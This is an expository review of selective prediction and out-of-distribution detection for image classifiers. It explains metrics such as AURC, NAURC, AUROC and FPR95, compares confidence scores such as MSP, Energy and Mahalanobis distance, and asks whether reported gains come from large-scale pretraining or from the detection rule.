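# Does large-scale pretraining or the algorithm explain gains in selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection?

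## What selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection measure

Selective prediction, also called selective classification, lets a machine-learning model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The related task of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is to flag inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Both help people use an imperfect model where mistakes are serious. For example, a diagnostic classifier can pass uncertain scans to a doctor and handle the rest.

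Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In most of it, researchers take a trained network, called the backbone, compute a number that represents its confidence, and compare that number with a threshold. The backbone turns an image into features (a long list of numbers describing the image) and then into one raw score per class, called a logit. The rule for computing the confidence number and applying the threshold is called a selector if it decides whether the classifier answers, and a detector if it decides whether the input is out-of-distribution. A rule that doesn't require retraining the backbone is called a post-hoc method. Post-hoc methods are easy to invent and test, so there are many of them.

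Suppose a paper proposes a new abstention rule, tests it on a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and beats the old rule. The new rule may be better at spotting mistakes on any network, or it may work only because web-trained features have some property that a more modest network lacks. If the old rule's result came from a weaker network in an earlier paper, the new rule may have contributed nothing. The same uncertainty arises for the likelihood-ratio selectors in *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), which tests them on two large pretrained models and then repeats the experiment on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of roughly 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. How much such a repeat can settle depends on what the reported metrics measure, and some of them respond far more to the backbone than to the rule.

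### Coverage, risk and the area under the curve

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f predicts a label for an image x, and the selector g outputs 1 to answer or 0 to abstain. In practice, g answers when a confidence score s(x) exceeds a threshold γ. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) test a network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. The network misclassifies about 29% of all the test images, but about 6% of the half it is most confident about. The curve depends only on how the score ranks the images, so two scores that rank the test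 set identically produce the same curve, even if their values differ.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) calls it the foremost metric in the field. However, it is hard to say what counts as a good AURC.

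The best any score can do is to rank every wrong answer below every right one. A classifier with overall error rate r then makes no mistakes until coverage reaches 1 − r, because the selector has held all of them back. Beyond that point errors have to come in. At coverage 1 − r + x, a share x of all the inputs are accepted errors, and the risk is x / (1 − r + x). Geifman and colleagues integrate this from x = 0 to x = r and get:

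AURC of a perfect ordering ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

A score that orders the images at random leaves the risk at r for every coverage, so its AURC is r. The classifier's error rate therefore determines both the best possible AURC and the random one. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that an AURC of 0.05 can be perfect for one classifier and no better than chance for another. By the formula above, the first classifier would have an error rate of about 30% and the second 5%.

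Their remedy is the normalised AURC, or NAURC, which places the measured value between the two extremes:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ordering) / (r − AURC of a perfect ordering)

Zero is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. A score that does worse than chance lands above 1.

If a classifier errs on 20% of its test images, the perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.2 + 0.8 ln(0.8), or about 0.0215. A selector with an AURC of 0.06 then has an NAURC of (0.06 − 0.0215) / (0.2 − 0.0215), or about 0.22. This means its AURC is a little more than three quarters of the way from that of a random ordering to that of the perfect one.

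With a backbone that errs on only 10% of the images and a selector of the same quality, as measured by NAURC, the perfect AURC drops to about 0.005 and the measured AURC to about 0.026. The measured AURC more than halves even though the selector is no better. Because AURC mixes backbone accuracy with selector quality, a table of AURC values from different backbones is little help in comparing selectors.

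This problem disappears when all the selectors use the same backbone. Both extremes are then constant, so AURC and NAURC rank the selectors in the same order. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) insist in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that comparisons of confidence scores should hold the classifier fixed, and they note that some earlier comparisons did not.

NAURC mostly separates selector quality from classifier accuracy, but Cattelan and Silva found that more accurate classifiers still tend to have lower NAURC, even after tuning each one's confidence score. This may not be a flaw in the metric, since a better classifier may really be better at ranking its own mistakes. Either way, a low NAURC on a large pretrained model can't be credited to the selector without a baseline on the same model. Cattelan and Silva also describe NAURC differences below 0.003 as invisible on the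 curve, and in their averages they ignore gains of 0.01 or less.

AURC also gives the most weight to errors made with high confidence. An error near the top of the confidence ranking is in the accepted set at almost every coverage level, including very low ones, where a single error makes up much of the risk. An error at rank k among n predictions adds roughly ln(n/k)/n to AURC, so with 10,000 predictions, an error at rank 10 weighs about ten times as much as one at rank 5,000. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this is too much weight, and that NAURC has the same flaw because it is a linear function of AURC. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs. This substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of the six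 datasets they tested. A small advantage in AURC may therefore come from a few confident errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Test images can differ from training images in two ways. Under covariate shift, the appearance changes but the class stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a sketch of one. Under semantic shift, the class is new, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. Researchers now use "OOD detection" mostly to mean detecting semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, explicitly counts covariate-shifted images as known, because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. Its "full-spectrum" test includes such images in the known set, and the detector should accept them.

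Unknown classes also vary in difficulty. Near-OOD images closely resemble the known classes, and far-OOD images don't. The split is intuitive for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals: pictures of other objects are near, while handwritten digits and textures are far. The line is harder to draw for the thousand varied classes of ImageNet-1K, so Zhang and colleagues based it on how well existing detectors did. They put the test sets where detectors did badly (SSB-hard and NINCO) in the near group and those where detectors did well (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) in the far group. A "near" label on ImageNet therefore partly reflects how badly earlier detectors did on that test set.

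Heng and Soh argue that semantic shift is becoming less important because a model like CLIP accepts any list of class names, so a user can extend the list to suit the task. But users can only add classes they anticipate, so detecting new classes still matters.

The two most common metrics for out-of-distribution detection are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of unknown images that pass a threshold set so that 95% of known images pass, so lower values are better.

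The same change to a detector can affect FPR95 and AUROC very differently, because FPR95 describes one operating point and AUROC averages over all of them. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) replaced the standard confidence score with a new one on a network for CIFAR-10. Averaged over six OOD test sets, FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, but AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the texture images, FPR95 improved while AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

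FPR95 depends on which group counts as "positive", so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues count known images as positive, which gives the definition above, as did the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022). In the second version, Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

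### Where the two tasks part

Selective prediction and OOD detection use the same methods, and often the same scores, but an in-distribution image that the classifier gets wrong should be rejected in selective prediction and accepted in OOD detection.

| Input | A selector should | A detector should |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, right answer | answer | accept |
| Known class, wrong answer | abstain | accept |
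| Known class in unfamiliar style, right answer | answer | accept |
| Known class in unfamiliar style, wrong answer | abstain | accept |
| Unknown class | abstain | reject |

The two tasks coincide in the last row because a classifier that can only choose among known labels is always wrong about an unknown class. Liang and colleagues observe that even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not catch any of the classifier's mistakes on known classes. An imperfect detector can also reject images of known classes that the classifier labeled correctly.

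Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, not whether any of them does. A photograph that could show either of two known breeds should get low confidence even though it is in-distribution. A cat-dog classifier may also assign high confidence to an airplane if it shares the features that separate cats from dogs. Using the classifier's features instead of its confidence doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector using the network's features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

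They conclude that detecting unknown classes with a supervised classifier is misconceived. That seems too strong as a practical verdict, since the same detectors do well on many benchmarks, but the example does show how much the backbone limits the detector. If the backbone's features don't separate the new class from the old ones, no detection rule applied to them can. Pretraining on wider data matters so much because it can change which features the backbone learns.

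### Six confidence scores

A few scores serve as baselines throughout this literature. In the table, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … are the logits in descending order, K is the number of classes, and φ is the backbone's feature vector for the image. For every score, a higher value means more confidence.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | exp(z₁) / sum of exp(z_k) over all classes | one class takes most of the probability |
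| MaxLogit | z₁ | some class has strong raw evidence |
| Energy | ln of the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes | the classes together have strong raw evidence |
| RLog | z₁ − z₂ | the winner is well clear of the runner-up |
| Mahalanobis distance | largest value over classes c of −(φ − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ − μ_c) | the features lie close to the centre of some class |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | minus the distance from φ, scaled to length 1, to its k-th nearest training feature | the training set has similar images |

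Of these, MSP, the maximum softmax probability, has been a standard baseline the longest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and MSP is the largest of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it for both tasks in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, and known images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The probabilities themselves were unreliable, and a digit classifier given random noise had an average confidence of 91%. MSP was still useful because misclassified and unfamiliar inputs tended to score lower. If softmax probabilities were the true probabilities, MSP would be the best possible selector, a result that goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow in 1970. They usually aren't, so other scores may do better.

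MaxLogit is the largest logit, without the softmax normalisation. Energy is a smoothed version of MaxLogit. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that Energy exceeds the largest logit by at most ln K, which is about 6.9 for a thousand classes. (Liu and colleagues define energy with the opposite sign, as in physics, and use its negative as the score.) The logarithm of MSP equals MaxLogit minus Energy, so MSP discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the gaps between them. In one example from Liu and colleagues, MSP barely separates a CIFAR-10 image from a photograph of a house number, scoring them 1.0 and 0.99, while Energy scores them 11.19 and 7.11.

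A selector, though, may not need the overall level of the logits, which MSP and RLog discard. In a three-class problem, for example, one image might have logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another 5, 0 and 0. MaxLogit and Energy score the first image higher, while MSP and RLog score the second higher (the MSP values are 0.73 and 0.99). The first image's high logits suggest that it resembles the training data, which is a good reason for a detector to accept it. But two of its classes are nearly tied, so the prediction could easily be wrong, and a selector has good reason to abstain.

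Unlike MSP, RLog (short for raw logits) uses only the top two classes. Liang and colleagues revived it from older work on support vector machines and a 1989 handwriting recogniser. Its main advantage is that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change how it orders the images. The same multiplication changes no predictions, but it can reorder the images under MSP and make the selector look better or worse. Liang and colleagues prove that the MSP ordering converges to the RLog ordering as the multiplier grows.

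RLog and MSP can differ greatly when there are many classes. Suppose the top logit exceeds each of the other 999 by 5. RLog is 5, but MSP is only about 0.13 because the other classes' small probabilities add up. Now suppose the top logit exceeds the second by 2 and the remaining classes have negligible probability. RLog falls to 2, but MSP rises to 0.88. Which ordering is better depends on whether the low-ranked logits carry information or noise, and that depends on how the network was trained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found this kind of dependence in OOD detection. On a ResNet-50d, subtracting the contribution of the other logits helped, as MSP does. On a MobileNetV3, adding that contribution helped, as Energy does. On a Swin Transformer, MaxLogit alone had the lowest FPR95 of the three. A paper that tested only one of these networks could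 therefore have favored any of the three scores, depending on the network it chose.

The last two scores ignore the logits and measure distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance uses the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a single shared covariance matrix S to measure how far a new image lies from the nearest class average. Dividing by the covariance means a deviation counts for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. The score treats each class as a Gaussian. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the score, computing it over several layers of the network after shifting the input slightly towards the closest class. Later work, including Heng and Soh's, mostly uses a single layer.

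The k-nearest-neighbour distance drops the Gaussian assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) introduced the usual form, which scales every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance to the k-th closest training image. This requires storing a set of training features and choosing k. Liang and colleagues, who used logits instead of features, found the results very sensitive to k and settled on 2. Heng and Soh recommend 25 to 50 for their own neighbour-based scores.

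Both distance scores depend on the geometry of the backbone's features, so replacing the backbone changes the distances they are based on. Their performance would therefore probably change the most, for better or worse, when the backbone is replaced.

### The backbones

The backbones in these experiments differ mainly in their training data. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, is trained only on ImageNet-1K in its standard form. ImageNet-21K models are first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 categories, and then on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. EfficientNet-V2-XL, one of the networks Cattelan and Silva examined, was trained this way.

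CLIP, from OpenAI, learned to match web images with their captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, so its logits measure how similar the image is to each name. EVA is a very large vision transformer that first learned to predict CLIP's features for hidden parts of an image; the version in these experiments was then trained on ImageNet labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3, both from Meta, learned from images without labels or captions, about 142 million for DINOv2 and 1.7 billion for DINOv3. They produce features but no class scores. The two distance scores can use those features directly, given labelled examples to compute the class averages, but the four logit scores need a classifier trained on the features.

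## How pretraining improves results when the detection rule stays the same

An unchanged rule such as MSP usually does better on a large pretrained network than on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. The pretrained network is usually a more accurate classifier, which mainly helps selective prediction because there are fewer errors to reject. Its richer features mainly help OOD detection, because they may separate an unknown class from known ones that a narrowly trained network would confuse it with. Accuracy also has some effect on OOD detection, as features do on selective prediction.

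### Fewer mistakes to catch

In selective prediction, a classifier's accuracy directly affects its AURC. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ImageNet classifiers against corrected labels. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K alone got 15.1% of the images wrong, while EVA-02-L, a pretrained successor to EVA, got 8.5% wrong. If both models had an NAURC of 0.2, that difference alone would halve the AURC, from about 0.040 to 0.020.

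The effect on OOD detection is less direct. Known images that are hard to classify tend to have a low MSP. The more of these images there are, the lower the FPR95 threshold has to be, which lets more unknown images pass too. With a better classifier, fewer known images are hard to classify.

Li and colleagues plotted the AUROC of MSP against ImageNet accuracy for 54 models, covering nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. The unknown images came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap with ImageNet-1K. Among models with low to medium accuracy, AUROC rose with accuracy in nearly a straight line. From about 75% accuracy upwards, models with similar accuracy differed much more, and the pretraining data made more of the difference. (Some of the best had trained on ImageNet-21K itself, so the "unknown" classes weren't new to them.)

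Some images also remain hard however accurate the classifier is. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so even an excellent classifier should assign them lower confidence. When Li and colleagues used MSP and similar scores to separate these images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

### Features that a narrow classifier discards

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, use information theory to explain why training on a single domain, such as X-rays, leaves a detector with so little useful information. When every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help tell one disease from another, so training doesn't encourage the network to represent that information. But a detector could use it to recognize a photograph of a dog as out-of-distribution.

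Their proof treats training as minimising

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where x is the image, z its features, y its label, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises features for carrying information and the second rewards them for predicting the label. Information about the domain adds to the penalty and earns no reward, so the best features contain none of it. The proof assumes that domain information is independent of class information and that training compresses the features completely. Real training doesn't go that far, so the result is better read as a tendency.

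The experiments fit this explanation fairly well. With frozen pretrained features and a nearest-neighbour detector, Yang and colleagues got an FPR95 of 0.9% on images from other domains and 79.7% on new classes from the same domain. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the narrow datasets, the figures were 38.9% and 61.8%. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the features that distinguish classes but weakened those that help detect images from other domains.

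Pretraining therefore helps only if the features it produces vary with what makes an input unfamiliar. Learning without labels doesn't guarantee this either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) shows that detection must fail when the features that determine the label are independent of those the self-supervised task needs. For example, a network could represent faces well and still miss an unfamiliar facial expression.

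### Early comparisons with the same rule

In 2018, He and colleagues argued that pretraining mostly speeds up training and that a network trained from scratch for long enough catches up. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that this holds for accuracy but not for robustness or uncertainty. In one experiment, they compared two networks with the same Wide ResNet architecture and the same detector, MSP. They trained one from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They pretrained the other on shrunken ImageNet-1K images, then fine-tuned it on the known classes for 10 or 20 epochs. They tested each on eight sets of unknown images, and the table gives the mean AUROC over five runs.

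| Known images | From scratch | Pretrained | Test sets where pretraining hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% | none |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% | CIFAR-10 (75.5% to 75.3%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% | blobs (76.2% to 69.5%), Places365 (76.8% to 74.6%), LSUN (73.2% to 71.6%), ImageNet-21K (72.7% to 71.7%) |

Most of the gain of almost 14 points on CIFAR-100 comes from two sets of random noise. AUROC rose from 48.8% to 96.5% on Gaussian noise, and from 52.3% to 98.8% on Rademacher noise, where every value is one of two extremes. The average gain over the other six sets was only about 2.6 points. There was no gain on CIFAR-10, which is the hardest kind of test because its classes resemble the known ones.

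The evidence for pretraining is even weaker on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes. The average improves only because of Gaussian noise, and without it falls slightly. This was also the cleanest of the three comparisons, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed those 200 classes from the pretraining data. For the CIFAR experiments, the pretraining data included many classes related to the known ones, such as dozens of dog breeds. None of the three comparisons is perfectly controlled, because the networks trained from scratch used dropout, a form of regularisation, and the fine-tuning runs didn't.

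Pretraining at least halved the typical gap between confidence and actual accuracy on all three datasets, from 8.5% to 4.2% on Tiny ImageNet. But AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the images, so better calibrated probabilities don't necessarily make a better detector.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommended testing new methods on pretrained networks. In one of their experiments with mislabelled training data, a correction method called Forward lowered the error measure on CIFAR-100 from 55.4% to 52.6% when training started from scratch, but raised it from 39.1% to 42.8% with pretraining. Results from only one starting point would therefore have been misleading about the other.

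Two years later, pretraining made a much larger difference on a hard test. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the unknown one in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 85%. They fine-tuned several networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, including Vision Transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and BiT models, which are large ResNets.

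| Backbone | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC with MSP | AUROC with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT ResNet-101, triple width | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 combined | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

When Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves, they scored about 96%.

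Even with MSP, ViT-B/16 beat the previous record of 85% by almost 7 points. Switching to the Mahalanobis distance on the same backbone added another 3.6 points, bringing the result to 95.5%. Comparing only this result with the old record would credit the Mahalanobis distance with a gain of more than 10 points, although about two thirds of that gain came with the backbone. The gain from switching to the Mahalanobis distance also varied with the backbone, from about half a point on the smaller BiT model to 6.4 points on the larger one.

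Accuracy alone doesn't explain these results, because equally accurate models can have different features. The larger BiT model was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16, yet its AUROC with MSP was 8 points lower. Fort and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 early, so that its accuracy (88.7%) roughly matched that of a version pretrained without labels (89.0%). With MSP, the version pretrained with labels reached an AUROC of 88.8%, while the other reached 81.3%. The ImageNet-21K labels may have helped so much partly because they cover animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10.

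Easier versions of these tests are now nearly solved without fine-tuning the backbone. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) used MSP on frozen DINOv3 features to tell CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers. With an ordinary linear classifier as the last layer, FPR95 was 3.2%, and a new way of training that layer reduced it to 0.8%.

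### Splitting a detector's error

These comparisons show that the backbone matters, but not how much of the remaining error a better detector could remove. Li and colleagues estimate this by giving a classifier information that no real detector has.

The oracle is a linear classifier trained on a backbone's features to distinguish known images from one particular set of unknown images. Its performance is measured by AUROC on held-out images. If even the oracle misclassifies some unknown images as known, the features probably don't distinguish them, and changing the detector won't help.

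Next, they measure how much performance a detector loses by using features that are irrelevant to the particular unknown images. They run a principal component analysis on the known and unknown images together to find the directions in which the features vary most. They then compute the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and keep whichever number gives the highest AUROC. This also requires the unknown images, so it is another diagnostic rather than a usable detector.

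Writing A for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis detector splits into three parts:

1 − A(ordinary) = [1 − A(oracle)] + [A(selected) − A(ordinary)] + [A(oracle) − A(selected)]

A detector's error can be split into the error from indistinguishable features, the error from irrelevant features, and everything else. Suppose the ordinary detector scores 0.75, the version with selected features 0.86, and the oracle 0.90. The backbone's indistinguishable features then account for 0.10 of the total error of 0.25, irrelevant features for 0.11, and the detector's other shortcomings for 0.04.

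A simple calculation shows how extra features can do so much harm. If there are 768 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and unknown images differ from known ones in only one of them, by 3 standard deviations, a linear classifier that uses this feature alone has an AUROC of about 0.98. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 768 features, so random variation in the other 767 hides most of the difference, and its AUROC is only about 0.56. With 32 features, including the useful one, it would be about 0.76.

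Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves that when the unknown images differ from the known ones by a shift in the average, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fitted on known images depends only on the size of the shift relative to the normal variation, not on its direction. A classifier trained on both groups can use the direction.

Li and colleagues found that selecting the relevant features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet-1K (two ResNets and two ViTs). For the ViTs, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. However, the best features differed between unknown sets. On one ViT, the 32 directions that were best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist species much worse. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two detectors designed to discount irrelevant features using only known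 images, gave little or no improvement on the ViTs.

The oracle isn't a strict upper bound, though, because it is linear, and a distance score can separate groups that a linear classifier can't, for example when the unknown images surround the known ones. Li and colleagues call it a proxy for the best possible performance. In Balachandran's experiments, a plain distance score beat the supervised classifier in one case, though the classifier used a different summary of the network's behaviour. The oracle can also overestimate what a real detector could achieve, because it can specialise in one unknown set while a real detector has to handle all of them.

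### Larger backbones raise the ceiling

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 models, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K to versions of CLIP and DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features fell very slowly as the models grew. Even on the largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect.

Label errors may explain some of that. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that at least 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 1.3%, show something outside the 1,000 classes. If the known images in the oracle test had such errors at the same rate, the errors could explain at most about 1.3 points.

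Li and colleagues also tried six detectors on each backbone, and even the best did worse than the oracle at every scale they tested. The gap was substantial, and selecting the relevant features again recovered much of it. So a larger backbone raises the best performance a detector could reach, and improving the detector can bring results part of the way there.

Some detectors also benefit more than others. On ImageNet-OOD, replacing a ResNet-50 with DINOv2 ViT-G/14 reduced FPR95 from 77.4% to 56.2% for MSP and from 80.4% to 44.8% for MaxLogit. MaxLogit therefore performed worse than MSP with the smaller backbone but much better with the larger one.

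Newer backbones show the same pattern on a harder test. Rozumnyi and colleagues turned the 655 stray ImageNet images into a benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k, and ran 21 detectors on each of their eight backbones. The table gives the FPR95 for five of them.

| Backbone | MSP on Fi-ImageNet-1k | Best of 21 on Fi-ImageNet-1k | Best of 21 on ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 80.2% | 64.1% |
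| ConvNeXt V2-L | 77.3% | 67.8% | 25.7% |
| EVA-02-L | 70.5% | 65.0% | 18.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 68.7% | 40.7% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 64.4% | 38.4% |

The last two columns are somewhat flattering, since they take the best detector for each backbone and test set after the fact. With only 655 images, differences of a few points on Fi-ImageNet-1k may also be noise. But DINOv3-7B is a striking case. It has 6.7 billion parameters, yet with MSP it did only 5.6 points better than the ResNet-50. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance did almost 16 points better than MSP on the same DINOv3 features. The features contained useful information that MSP didn't pick up. (Elsewhere, differences between detectors have shrunk with better backbones, as *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found for two detectors that need no labels.)

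Rozumnyi and colleagues also estimated the best performance possible for eight models that, like CLIP, match images with text. The best detector that used only the names of the known classes had an average FPR95 of 77.8%. They then added names for possible unknown classes and rejected an image if too much of its similarity was to those names. With names from a language model, the average fell to 58.6%. With the true names of the unknown classes, it fell to 13.8%, and to 6.0% for the best model. The features were good enough to separate most of these images, but the detectors usable in practice lacked the right list of names.

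The ceiling on detection performance can also be very low. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Even classifiers trained with supervision to identify the unfamiliar materials had an average AUROC of about 0.54, so a better detector would have had hardly any signal to use.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Beyond these measurements, Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on known classes is the wrong tool for detecting unknown ones (*Position*, Li, Lu and colleagues, ICML 2025; an extended version adds more experiments). In their view, larger models don't remove the problem, because the detectors built on them still measure something other than whether an input belongs to an unknown class.

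An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that describing known data well and detecting unknown data are different tasks. They fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance to a ResNet-50's features, then deliberately worsened the fit by gradually replacing the model's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As the fit to the known images worsened, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

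They also tested a popular remedy, outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outside images. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed, which a classifier should still recognize.

The diagnosis seems right to me only in part, or rather the blame seems misplaced.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is out-of-distribution are proportional to p(x | unknown) / p(x | known). A detector fitted only on known images can at best estimate the denominator, whether or not it uses a classifier. Li and colleagues find that generative models, which estimate the denominator directly, also have serious failures. No better way of training on known images would supply the missing information about the numerator. The oracle has examples of the unknown images, so the distance to it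 isn't a fair measure of what a detector should achieve.

A detector can also be useful even if its score is an imperfect test of whether an input is out-of-distribution. With its best detector, EVA-02-L had an FPR95 of 1.2% on plants from iNaturalist and 16.9% on NINCO, although its FPR95 reached 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The argument against such scores applies most strongly to a network that has learned only from the known classes. Pretraining relaxes that condition, and Li and colleagues accept that pretraining over many classes generally helps.

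When the features are good, a few examples of the unknown classes can improve detection a lot. Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their ViT's features with one image of each CIFAR-10 class, and the AUROC rose from 96% to 98.7%. With ten images of each, it reached 99.5%. But someone has to anticipate the unknown classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that had cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

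## How researchers separate the method's contribution from the backbone's

To separate the effect of a better rule from that of a better backbone, researchers need at least four results. They need to test both the old rule and the new one on a small model trained only on ImageNet-1K and on a large web-pretrained model, using the same test images throughout. The AURC values in this table are invented and given in hundredths.

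| | Old rule | New rule | Method gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ImageNet-1K-only model | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Large web-pretrained model | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Backbone effect | 10 | 12 | |

The method gain is the improvement from changing the rule while keeping the same backbone, and the backbone effect is the change from swapping the backbone while keeping the same rule. The interaction is the difference between the two method gains, 4 − 2 = 2. It always equals the difference between the two backbone effects, which here is 12 − 10 = 2.

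Suppose a paper compares only the old rule on the small backbone with the new rule on the large one, and AURC falls from 20 to 6. If the rule is changed first, it accounts for 2 of the 14 points and the backbone for 12. If the backbone is changed first, the rule accounts for 4 and the backbone for 10. Both splits are correct, because 2 of the points appear only when the new rule and the large backbone are combined.

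The size of an interaction also depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. In the table, the new rule cuts AURC by 10% on the small model and 40% on the large one, and the gain is also larger in points on the large model. If AURC on the large model had instead fallen from 10 to 9, the gain would have been 10% on both models but half as many points on the large one.

Using NAURC can change the conclusion again. If the small model errs on 30% of the images and the large one on 15%, the old rule has an NAURC of 0.60 on the small model and 0.64 on the large one, so its apparent backbone effect of 10 points came entirely from better accuracy. The new rule has an NAURC of 0.52 on the small model and 0.35 on the large one, so the interaction remains and looks larger than before.

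### How pretraining can hide or enlarge a gain

A detector's gains tend to be hard to see when scores are already near the maximum. For example, a detector might raise AUROC from 80% to 90% on a small model and from 99% to 99.5% on a large one. It halves the shortfall both times, but the second gain is easy to dismiss as noise. Label errors, like those in ImageNet, can also lower the maximum achievable score. A harder test set leaves more room to measure the detector's effect.

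A baseline that works badly on the large backbone makes the method's contribution look larger. On ImageNet, Heng and Soh report an NAURC of 0.54 for MSP on CLIP and 0.25 on a ResNet-50, while one of their own selectors reaches about 0.19 on both. The gain over MSP is nearly seven times as large on CLIP, almost entirely because MSP performs so poorly there.

Researchers can isolate the new rule's contribution by comparing it with the best old rule on each backbone and tuning the old rule as carefully as the new one. For MSP, the obvious setting to tune is the temperature, a constant that divides all the logits before the softmax.

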